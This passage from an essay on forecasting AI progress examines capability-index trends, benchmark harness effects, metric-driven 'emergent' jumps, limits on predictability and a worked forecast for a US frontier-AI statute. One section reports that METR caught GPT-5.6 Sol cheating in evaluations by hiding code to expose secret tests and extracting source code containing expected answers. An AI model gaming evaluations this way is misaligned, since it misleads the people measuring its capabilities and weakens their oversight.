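All of these slopes except the last come from the index. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI split the record at April 2024 and found a slope of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after. In the newer one, it separated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from other models, and found 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The choice between 14 and 15 hardly matters for near dates, because it changes the predicted crossing date for a threshold ten points away by about 17 days.

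An error in the slope shifts the forecast date more when progress is slow. If the slope is between 2 and 4 points a year, a gain of ten points takes between 2.5 and 5 years, and the range of likely dates extends further on the late side than on the early side. If the slope might fall to zero, the forecast should include some probability that the threshold is never reached.

The same rule applies to deadlines. At 14 points a year, a standard deviation of 4 points in the index's level corresponds to about 15 weeks in the date it reaches the threshold. If the index follows the trend with that uncertainty, it has about a 22% chance of reaching 180 by 30 June 2027 and an 85% chance by the end of that year. The choice of deadline therefore sets the distance to the threshold, even if someone chose the end of the year only because it was a round date.

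### An index that moves in steps

The record ECI score stays flat until a company releases a better model. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. No model in Epoch's data had beaten it by 1 September, although the extended trend had reached 165.2 by then. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra came out days later and scored 166.

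The trend forecast the level very well, giving 165.3 for the week of Astra's release. But for the question "Will any model released by 1 September score at least 165?", the trend implied "yes" and the answer was "no". On 1 September the record was 2.7 points below the trend line, or about ten weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The threshold was so close to the forecast that the answer to a question about a trend depended on OpenAI's decision about when to launch.

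A model's score on the index can also change after its release. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, tying with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had gained about two points without any change to the model, presumably because Epoch had updated its data, so whether it passed 165 depends on when someone checks. Individual scores are also uncertain, with a 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 of 159.3 to 165.8. A careful question would specify the edition of the index and whether later revisions count.

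### One result, several answers

Even the same test of the same model can produce values on both sides of a threshold. An example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, run by the ARC Prize foundation. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software that connects a model to a test).

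With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness even with reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

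An AI reached 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 with one harness but not with the other. A threshold of 50% would have avoided the problem, because both scores exceed it. ARC Prize, which now publishes both scores, considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies, and the Provider Adapter a test of what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. A question about which company leads should probably use the Standard score, while a question about what AI can do has more reason to use the Provider Adapter score.

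OpenAI's launch announcement gave only the higher figure and described the benchmark as saturated. Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW pointed this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that its own coverage had made the same comparison. Attentive forecasters had some warning, because in July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how keeping a model's reasoning and condensing its conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

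METR's disputed result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on a rule about cheating. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. It then calculated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways.

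| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

From 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of rule changes the result by as much as a year and a half of progress would. A question with a threshold of 24 hours would resolve "no" under the rule in the first row and "yes" under the other two.

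Even if a question required METR's standard method, a resolver would still have to decide whether the result counts, because METR says that none of the three values is a robust measurement. METR judged more broadly that the model was not far beyond its rivals, which fits the lowest value better than the highest.

The third case is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had scored 35 of the 42 points. Both systems solved five problems and scored nothing on the sixth. The cutoff for a gold medal that year was also 35, so one point fewer would have meant silver.

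A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 when the gold cutoff was 29. "Will an AI reach a gold-medal score this year?" was therefore a very close question in both years, even though the systems had improved by a whole problem. Forecasters also had to predict the cutoff, which depends on the contestants' scores. The jury sets it after the marking so that roughly a twelfth of the contestants receive gold.

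Who marked the solutions could also have mattered. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its solutions. A question that required official marking would have resolved "yes" on Google DeepMind's result alone.

A question that sounds nearly equivalent would have had the opposite answer. When Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a public bet about the Olympiad, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. In July 2025 both systems reached the gold cutoff, but neither solved problem six, the hardest.

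### Faults of wording

The harness and cheating problems both occur because question writers can't foresee every way a result might arrive. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, describes several such problems, five of which matter most here.

- Ambiguity means that a term has several meanings. "Will artificial general intelligence (AGI) exist by 2027?" is an example. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has it. Someone with a looser definition could answer "yes" today.
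- Underspecification means that the rules don't cover a situation that might occur. A question asks whether a reputable journal will report that speech recognition software makes fewer errors than people. An article then finds that the software is better in a few fields and worse in most, and the rules give no answer.
- A spurious resolution satisfies the rules but not their purpose. The guide imagines the question "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" and a US government that takes over Ford to secure car production. Ford has a research division for self-driving cars, so the answer is technically "yes".
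- A trivial pathway exists when something uninteresting decides the answer. A question about how little practice the best AI player of the video game Dota 2 would need in 2020 looks like one about learning methods. In fact it depended on whether OpenAI would bother to build another player.
- A badly chosen parameter puts the threshold where the answer teaches nothing. Nobody needed to ask whether the world would spend less than $100 trillion on AI research in 2020, since that was more than the whole world's economic output. A threshold between $30 billion and $100 billion might have been worth asking about.

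Of these, the trivial pathway most directly turns a question about a trend into one about an event. Another of the guide's examples is whether there would be any two-year period before 2024 in which the computing power used for the largest AI training run did not grow 32-fold, which means doubling about every five months. Companies run record-sized experiments only occasionally, so the answer could depend on when one of them happened to start the next, rather than on chips and budgets. The ECI record had the same problem in August 2026.

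Thresholds at the top of a scale can also cause problems. According to the guide, the date when AI can do 100% of jobs could be very different from the date for 99.999%, because a few odd jobs may be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. This follows from the date-error rule. Progress usually flattens near a ceiling, and when the slope is close to zero, a tiny difference in the level becomes a large difference in the date.

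The guide recommends fixing badly chosen parameters by setting them where uncertainty is greatest, which puts the threshold near the middle of the forecast. This is reasonable for writing informative questions, but a set written this way contains unusually many thresholds close to the forecast, so its topics will look more event-like than they are to anyone sorting the questions.

Bosse and colleagues' questions may show some of this. Their automated checks removed questions that were too easy to be interesting. They also planned to discard questions as trivial if a simple forecaster gave them a probability below 2% or above 98%, but found so few that they kept them. Expert forecasters who reviewed a sample still called about 17% trivial or otherwise uninteresting, and about 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

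Asking for the number itself avoids much of the difficulty. A forecaster who gives a full distribution for the index in September 2027 has given a probability for 170, 180 and every other threshold, and a score of 179 no longer counts as a complete miss. The question still needs rules about editions and harnesses, and the format doesn't help with inherently yes/no questions, such as whether a government will ban a product.

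### Jumps that come from the metric

Some thresholds are in the measurement rather than the question. These became the subject of an important dispute after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If AI abilities appear without warning, many questions about future scores are event-like, however long the record of past scores is.

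*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten digits, a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. If the test credits only fully correct answers, the score is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
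| --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because weak models can score zero by chance. On a 100-question test, a model with a true score of 0.6% has a more than 50% chance of getting every question wrong and appearing to have no ability.

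Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family of models. When they replaced all-or-nothing marking with a measure of how many symbols were wrong, the jumps in performance became fairly smooth curves. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two metrics, both of which give either full credit or none for each question. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

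Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, answered that people often care about the harsh metric, since a sum with one wrong digit is no use to someone who needs the total. This is a fair point about what matters, but it doesn't refute the claim about forecasting. If the smooth metric rises predictably, a forecaster can project it and then work out when the harsh score will rise sharply. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 in 2023, when it predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It also reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

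Later work casts doubt on the idea that a better metric removes every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. Even with continuous metrics, scores on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value.

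In 2024, Schaeffer and a larger group found a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests. The score depends on how much probability a model assigns to each wrong option as well as to the right one. Forecasters therefore have to predict how all of these probabilities change with scale, and those for the wrong options are much harder to predict from general progress.

Chance also affects whether a model of a given size learns a task. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained small models of the same size from different random starting points. Near the size at which an ability seemed to appear, some runs learned the task and others didn't. The share of successful runs could rise gradually with size while any single series of models showed a jump. If a company can afford only one very large training run, the result depends partly on luck, and changing the metric doesn't remove that.

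The ARC-AGI-3 results from 2026 can support either a trend-like or an event-like classification. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra, about two months later, scored 62.7%. Their ECI scores were only 4 points apart, at 162 and 166. Epoch fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the relation between ECI and each benchmark, and where that curve is steep, a small gain in ECI corresponds to a large gain in the benchmark score.

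On such a curve, the logarithm of the odds of success rises by a fixed amount per index point. For these two models it rose from −2.47 to 0.52, or about 0.75 per index point. At that rate the score would go from 10% to 90% over 5.9 index points, which takes about five months at 14 points a year. This is only an illustration, because a curve of this kind can be fitted to any two points, but it shows that the score on one test can rise suddenly while the index rises steadily.

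ARC Prize nevertheless considers Astra a "step-function change" in capability. It had expected AI models to need many more moves than people even after they learned to solve the games, but once a frontier model worked out how a game functioned, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. If understanding a game is close to all-or-nothing, part of the jump comes from the model rather than the scoring, and giving partial credit for good moves would not remove that part.

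On a smooth scale, a change of pace can also be hard to see until it is well under way. Epoch's trend for models without reasoning stood at about 133 in mid-September 2024. At the same slope, it would have reached 166 around the end of 2029, but Astra reached that level in September 2026.

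## The case against two categories

All four criteria come in degrees. A total may have 3.9 or 126 effective contributors, a record may cover seven or seventy years, and a threshold may lie half a standard deviation or three standard deviations from the forecast. Sorting questions into two groups discards these differences. The alternative is to measure predictability as a quantity.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, writes that predictability is a matter of degree, and that people can predict some aspects of the future more reliably and precisely than others. Two authors had called predictability irrelevant because societies can prepare by learning from experience and building resilient institutions. Bostrom replies that these preparations also depend on prediction, since experience helps only if its lessons will still apply.

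His standard for "some predictability" is low. A question meets it if we can rule out a single scenario or have any reason to think one outcome more likely than another. By that standard, almost every question about AI is somewhat predictable, including whether a chief executive will stay in the job.

Distant outcomes also aren't always harder to predict than near ones. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position an hour into a journey is hard to predict, but who will almost certainly have arrived after five hours. He thinks something similar may hold for technology. If research continues, people may eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, so it may be easier to predict which capabilities they will obtain than in what order or how they will use them. This is a conjecture that nobody can test soon, but if it's roughly right, some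 questions about a technology can be very predictable while others about the same technology are very unpredictable.

Armstrong and colleagues say the difference between grind and insight is one of degree, and they don't treat their other categories as strict either. They list six methods of prediction, including extending trends and relying on expert judgment, but say the list is meant to add clarity, not to force every prediction into a single category. Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of rapid AI progress, for example, combine Moore's law, an analogy with biological evolution and his own judgment.

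### Skill and luck on Twitter

A forecast can fail because the forecaster lacks data or a good model, or because the outcome depends on chance that no data would remove. The errors look the same, but more work can fix only the first kind. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to separate the two by predicting how many times people would share a post on Twitter.

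Their model of success is *s* = *f*(*q*) + ε. Here *q* is "skill", which covers every stable quality of the post, its author and its setting, and ε is luck. The share of the variation in success that a forecaster with perfect knowledge of *q* could explain is

*R*² = 1 − (average variance among posts of equal skill) ÷ (variance among all posts).

If the number of shares has a variance of 100 across all posts and 40 among posts of equal skill, no forecaster can achieve an *R*² above 0.6. That limit would be 1 if skill alone determined shares and 0 if luck alone did.

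The researchers collected posts from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language sites, and counted shares until the end of March. After removing spam, they had 852 million posts by about 51 million users. They described each post by its site, subject and time, and each author by followers, activity and account age. They also estimated topics for both, and calculated the average number of shares for the author's last 200 posts and for the last 200 posts with the same link. They trained their best model, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the first three weeks and used it to predict the fourth.

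| Information given to the model | *R*² |
| --- | --- |
| The post's content and topic | close to 0 |
| The same, plus the link's past success | well below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the author | nearly 0.2 |
| Facts about the author, including past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million posts with complete data | 0.48 |

More than half of the variation was still unexplained, even with far more data than almost any forecaster has. The author's past success alone predicted nearly as well as all the information combined, which suggests that more details of the same kind wouldn't help much. Martin and colleagues accept that an entirely new kind of information might.

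They therefore built an artificial network of 7 million users, in which they could know everything except how chance would play out. In each simulation, one user shares a "product" and others pass it on at random. The product's contagiousness is the average number of new people each sharer reaches. They ran 8 billion simulations, repeating each combination of starting user and contagiousness 1,000 times to see how much the results varied by chance.

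| Simulated world | Best possible *R*² |
| --- | --- |
| Every product equally contagious, forecaster knows everything but luck | 0.93 |
| Contagiousness averages 0.2 and varies by 15%, forecaster knows everything but luck | 0.60 |
| Every product has a contagiousness of 0.3, forecaster's estimate typically off by 20% | 0.8 |
| The same, typically off by 30% | below 0.6 |

In the first two worlds, all of the error comes from chance. Greater variety probably lowers *R*² because it adds highly contagious products, which spread further and more erratically. In the last two worlds, ignorance adds to the error, and a modest increase in it lowers *R*² a lot.

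The researchers conclude that the realistic limit on predictive accuracy is probably close to what they achieved on real posts. This is plausible but uncertain because their network is much simpler than Twitter and, as they acknowledge, *R*² is sensitive to a few extreme cases. But the case for measuring predictability doesn't depend on the exact limit. Calling the spread of posts either "trend-like" or "event-like" would hide the main finding that a forecaster can explain about half of the variation in it.

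The answer also depends on whether the forecaster has to predict individual outcomes or averages. In an earlier Twitter study, a model explained only about 34% of the variation between individual posts, but its average predictions matched average results almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98).

### Easy cases and hard ones

Martin and colleagues warn that success on easy cases is misleading evidence about hard ones. Predicting the number of flu cases in a city a few days ahead is very different from predicting the next flu pandemic months ahead, yet people who promote a forecasting method often cite success at the first kind of task as evidence that the method can do the second.

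Fewer than 3% of the Twitter posts were shared by ten or more users, so someone who always answers "no" to "Will at least ten users share this post?" is right more than 97% of the time without knowing anything about the post. Martin and colleagues criticize a study for claiming "high accuracy" at predicting which posts would pass a set number of shares, because a naive method did extremely well on the same task.

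Some forecasts look impressive because they are made late. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings, but by then the film has already succeeded or failed with its first audiences. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking" and don't count it as predicting success in advance. A forecast of the year's capital spending made in October has a similar advantage over one made in January.

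They also warn against the opposite mistake of dismissing all prediction because nobody may be able to predict financial crises with useful accuracy.

Two categories can encourage both mistakes, because each contains easy and hard questions. Someone might take good forecasts of next year's data-centre electricity use as support for a forecast of AI capabilities in 2036, because both questions are trend-like. Under the forecast-error formula for trends, however, the variance is many times larger ten years ahead than one year ahead. The variance grows smoothly with the horizon, so the question doesn't change from one kind to the other at any particular point.

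### A bound from entropy

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to estimate the best accuracy any method could achieve on a series. One uses entropy, the average uncertainty about the next value given all the earlier ones. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a series whose next value is always certain has an entropy of 0.

Suppose a series can take *C* values, and the most likely next value has probability *p*. Spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other *C* − 1 values gives the largest entropy possible for that *p*. A higher *p* makes this maximum smaller, so a series with a given entropy can't be predictable beyond a certain point. If *S* is the entropy in bits, the highest possible accuracy Π solves

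*S* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*C* − 1).

Suppose two companies compete for the top score on a test, and each month the leader has a 90% chance of keeping the lead. Over many years, each company leads half the time. A forecaster who ignores the order of the months finds an entropy of 1 bit and a bound of 50% on accuracy, the same as for a fair coin. Taking the current leader into account reduces the entropy to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. With two companies, the last term of the formula is zero because log₂ 1 = 0, so the bound is 90%, which a forecaster can reach by naming the current leader every month.

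That figure applies one month ahead. The chance that the present leader also leads *n* months from now is (1 + 0.8*ⁿ*)/2, so naming the present leader is still the best forecast.

| Months ahead | Best possible accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 6 | 63% |
| 12 | 53% |

The question is nearly settled a month ahead but close to 50/50 a year ahead, so any point at which its label changed would be arbitrary.

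The entropy bound on accuracy can be too high. Suppose the next leader is certain in half of all months and a coin toss in the other half, and forecasters can tell which kind of month it is. They can be right at most 75% of the time, but the average entropy is 0.5 bits, so the formula gives a bound of 89%.

The bound also depends on the resolution of the data. In the best-known application that Xu and colleagues describe, phone records from 45,000 people gave a bound of about 93% for predicting a person's next location. In another study, increasing the size of the map squares from 0.15 to about 3 square kilometres raised the bound from about 90% to 93%. A third study considered only places people could reach in one step, which lowered the estimates by more than 30% in some cases. A measured quantity can therefore depend on the analyst's choices, much as a label can.

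### Why most AI questions have no such number

The usual method of estimating entropy looks for repeated stretches in a series, and it is proven to give the right answer only as the series becomes infinitely long. Xu and colleagues warn that short series can produce large errors. The method works well for people's movements because phones record them constantly and people return to the same few places. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, happened once. A forecaster could create a series by combining it with other companies' launches, but would then have to decide which launches are comparable, which is the reference-class problem again.

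Numerical series, such as benchmark scores, need another method because they can take infinitely many values. Permutation entropy uses only the order of nearby values, such as "low, high, middle", and measures a series as more predictable if the same patterns recur often. Four values can come in 24 orders. A quarterly series of 30 values contains only 27 runs of four, or about one for each order, which is far too few to estimate how common each order is.

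Permutation entropy has a worse problem with AI records, because a record can't fall. In a series that rises at every step, each run of values has the same order, so the permutation entropy is zero and the series counts as perfectly predictable. Most forecasters want to know how fast the index will rise, but the entropy is zero whether it rises by 5 points a year or 50. Xu and colleagues say the measure is useful only for comparing series and its absolute value has no clear meaning.

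Another measure, the κ index, compares a model's errors on a series with its errors on the same values in random order. Random walks scored 0.875 out of 1 on the original version and 0.140 on a corrected version. Such a large difference is a reason for caution about any single number.

En Xu, who co-wrote the review, and other researchers proved that the best possible accuracy equals 1 minus the Bayes error rate, which is the error that even a perfect classifier can't avoid. Forecasters can therefore use established methods for estimating that rate. In tests on artificial series whose true predictability the researchers knew, these methods were more accurate than entropy. They still need many examples of the same process, and the process has to stay much the same while the examples accumulate. AI research may not meet the second condition if AI is speeding up its own development.

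### The exchange over long-range forecasts

A different way to measure predictability is to score old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to do this for forecasts of ten years or more, on behalf of Open Philanthropy. He found that past exercises teach very little, and gave seven reasons:

- Many forecasts are too vague to judge.
- The information needed to check them may not exist.
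- Forecasters rarely say how confident they are.
- There is usually no simple method to compare them with.
- Forecasters often have little incentive to be accurate.
- Few studies can show what made some forecasts better than others.
- Past forecasts may differ too much from the ones a grant-maker needs.

The first problem may bias any measurement. Muehlhauser's examples of precise forecasts include world population, the fuel efficiency of cars and carbon dioxide concentration, all for the year 2000. His vague ones include "reliable weather forecasts" and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". These are illustrations, not a random sample, but they suggest that old forecasts of measured quantities are easier to score than old forecasts of new inventions. A track record built from forecasts that someone can score would then provide too little evidence about the rest.

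Fourth, Brier scores alone don't measure how hard the questions were. In Muehlhauser's example, sports and weather, where data are plentiful, may be easier to forecast than new social movements or rare disasters. Comparing the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the past trend in a straight line, would show how hard the questions were, but most old studies don't include such a comparison.

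In an online discussion of the study, a former prediction-market trader argued that the question "How well can people forecast the long-term future?" has no answer. The Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, but nobody knows how a coin flipped in ten years will land. Averaging over all such facts would require listing and weighting every possible fact about the future, which is impossible.

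A chart from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, shows that its best forecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. The trader thinks the chart's shape depends less on how predictable the future is than on which questions the organisers chose. If the questions were about the Sun, accuracy would stay high however far ahead the forecasts were made, and if they were about coins, it would stay low.

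Another participant gave an example of how wording alone can affect such a chart. Suppose an earthquake has a constant 0.1% chance of happening each day, and the question is whether one will happen within a year. At the start, the chance of "no" is 0.999³⁶⁵, or 69%. If there has been no earthquake with 30 days left, the chance of "no" is 97%, so the forecaster has become more confident without learning anything new about the daily risk.

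In a further reply, someone called the trader's conclusion needlessly pessimistic. They thought that even an extremely crude classification of subjects by predictability would be useful, since it could capture much of what people care about and improve over time. Someone else added that people care about only a small part of all possible facts, so the impossible average isn't needed.

The trader is right that a single figure for "the future" would be meaningless, but that objection applies to measurement at least as much as to classification. Without some way of grouping questions, nobody can tell which past scores are relevant to a new question.

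### What a label can do before there are scores

The best reply in favour of two categories is that a forecaster can use the four criteria to label a question on the day someone writes it, but can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. Muehlhauser notes that even an ideal experiment on ten-year forecasts would take at least ten years to produce results, which is too long for a grant-maker who has to decide this year.

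Bosse and colleagues used a coarse label of this kind. They told an AI agent that a coin toss is a bad forecasting question, the future price of bitcoin an acceptable one and a contested election a good one, based on how much research would improve the forecast. This differs from predictability, since they also told the agent to reject questions whose answers are nearly certain. But their work shows that a rough judgment takes little enough effort to apply to many questions before anyone has forecast them.

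The timing argument is weaker for questions with long records. Farmer and Lafond could estimate the likely error of a solar-panel forecast in advance by testing their rule on earlier decades. So a measured quantity is sometimes available before the outcome, when similar outcomes already exist. Labels are most useful when there is no such record, but that is also when their quality is hardest to check.

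Labels also help a forecaster choose a method. Two questions can each have an 88% chance of "yes", but the forecaster should start from comparable cases if the question is event-like and from a data series if it is trend-like. Placing questions on a continuous scale doesn't remove that choice, just as a doctor who measures blood pressure on a continuous scale still has to decide whether to prescribe a drug.

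Someone who prefers measurement therefore has to accept that many AI questions have no usable number yet, and that borrowing one from past questions requires classifying questions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), a paper on AI forecasters, argues that how well language models forecast depends on what the question is about, and criticises earlier studies for not examining types of question closely. Finding such differences also requires sorting the questions first.

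The boundary between the two categories is partly arbitrary, and a question may cross it as the deadline approaches. Labels also need testing against scores once scores are available. The participant who defended crude classification conceded that it would miss much of the detail.

The method that Martin and colleagues applied to Twitter can also show how much detail a label loses. Suppose the best possible accuracy is 95%, 90% and 65% for three trend-like questions, and 95%, 60% and 55% for three event-like ones. The averages are 83% and 70%, so the label is somewhat informative, but it explains only 15% of the variance in predictability. If the figures were 95%, 92% and 88% for the trend-like questions and 65%, 60% and 55% for the event-like ones, the label would explain 95% of the variance, and measuring each question separately would add very little information.

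## What to do when the criteria disagree

The four criteria often conflict. A question about a new US law looks trend-like because records of past bills go back generations, and event-like because a single signature could decide the answer. Someone who wants one label has to decide which criterion takes priority.

A rule for combining the criteria works well if its label points the forecaster to the better starting point, either a data series, or comparable cases and likely decisions. As an illustration, the table applies the criteria to five questions as they stood in early December 2026. A reasonable person could change several of the ratings.

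| Question | Independent contributors | Record or base rate | Pivotal decision | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will the top Epoch Capabilities Index score be at least 184 at the end of 2027? | Trend: if one developer slips, another may set the record | Trend: steady growth since 2024 | Event: one launch date could decide | Event: 184 is the projection |
| How much will Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spend on capex in 2027? | Event: only four, with shared shocks | Trend: years of quarterly accounts | Trend: a 20% cut by one company moves the total by about 5% | Trend: none |
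| Will OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public by 30 June 2027? | Event: one company | Event: few comparable cases | Event: OpenAI decides alone | Event: a fixed deadline |
| Will a US federal statute binding frontier developers become law by the end of 2027? | Event: parties vote in blocs, so a few members decide | Trend: counts of bills since 1947 | Event: the president's signature | Event: a deadline halfway through a Congress |
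| What share of US firms will the Census Bureau report as using AI at the end of 2027? | Trend: a very large number of firms | Event: new wording since November 2025 | Trend: no single firm matters | Trend: none |

All four criteria agree only on the question about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September. If the index grows by 14 points a year, it will reach 184 at the end of 2027, so the probability that it crosses 184 by then is about 50%. The effective number of contributors to the capex total is 3.9, but a forecaster would still start from the companies' accounts.

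With a year to go, a data series is the better starting point for the index, capex and Census questions, while comparable cases and likely decisions are better for the release and statute questions. The last two questions in the table need a closer look because the record disagrees with the other three criteria for both.

### A federal statute for frontier developers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June draft that would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety plan and hire independent auditors every six months. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

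The resolution rules should specify which laws count. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, covers more than 40 federal AI bills and records one enactment, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law requires online platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images within 48 hours of notice. Meta runs such platforms and also trains AI models, so a loosely worded question about laws that impose duties on AI developers might already have resolved "yes". A better wording would count only laws whose duties apply to a company because it develops frontier models.

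The main candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might get a floor vote in December. Eleven related bills had passed a committee in July, but none had reached the House floor. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

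They would start again in a different Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so a bill supported by every Democrat would still need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

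A signature is uncertain because the two sides want different things. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trahan's rewritten bill would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

So far this looks event-like, but we also have a long record of what happens to bills. The first four rows below come from Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024). The last row combines the bill count from the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* with the law count from Legis1, a website that covers Congress.

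| Congress | Bills and joint resolutions introduced | Public laws | Share enacted | Average pages per law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80th (1947–48) | 10,797 | 906 | 8.4% | 2.5 |
| 100th (1987–88) | 9,588 | 713 | 7.4% | 6.8 |
| 110th (2007–08) | 11,179 | 460 | 4.1% | 16.7 |
| 117th (2021–22) | 15,234 | 362 | 2.4% | 24.2 |
| 118th (2023–24) | nearly 19,000 | 274 | 1.4% | – |

The share of bills enacted has fallen by a factor of six, but that exaggerates how much harder it has become to change the law. Washington Monthly points out that members introduce many bills only for publicity, and that large acts absorb smaller bills, which still count as failures. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health law, absorbed several. Laws have also grown longer on average, which fits this explanation. The same may happen this month to limits on chip exports, which lawmakers are trying to attach to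 the yearly defence bill.

The rate is much higher in state legislatures, where an industry group counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or 11.6%. A typical bill probably fails in either reference class, but the two rates differ by a factor of five.

Neither rate is the answer, because the question resolves yes if any qualifying bill passes. If Congress considered 20 such bills and each had an independent 2.4% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.976²⁰, or 38%. But the chances aren't independent, because 20 bills on one subject are mostly rival versions of the same law, and they all fail if Congress isn't ready to regulate frontier developers.

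The deadline lowers the probability. Legis1 found that 101 bills had become law in the first 534 days of the present Congress, and that earlier Congresses since 2003 nearly doubled their totals after that point. So nearly half of a Congress's bills that become law do so in roughly the last quarter of its two years. Day 362 of the next Congress falls at about the end of 2027. If bills become law at an even pace up to day 534, the next Congress will have only about a third of its laws by the end of 2027.

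A forecaster can combine all this by splitting the question into steps. Suppose there is a 25% chance that Congress passes a qualifying bill in time and a 60% chance that the president signs it. For the override, Brookings provides another base rate. From 1947 to 2022, Congress overrode 50 of 454 regular vetoes, or 11%. (A regular veto is one where the president returns the bill to Congress.) The forecast is then

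0.25 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.11) ≈ 16%.

The 25% and 60% are invented, but the formula shows that news from Congress could change the forecast more than news about the president's signature, even though the signature is the most visible pivotal decision. Learning that Congress had passed a bill would raise the forecast from 16% to 64%. Learning that the president would sign any such bill would raise it only to 25%, and learning that he would veto it would lower it to about 3%.

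### The share of firms using AI

The Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Each firm counts once in the headline figure, so a small shop adds as much as Amazon. Even allowing for shared suppliers, this question has more independent contributors than any other in the table.

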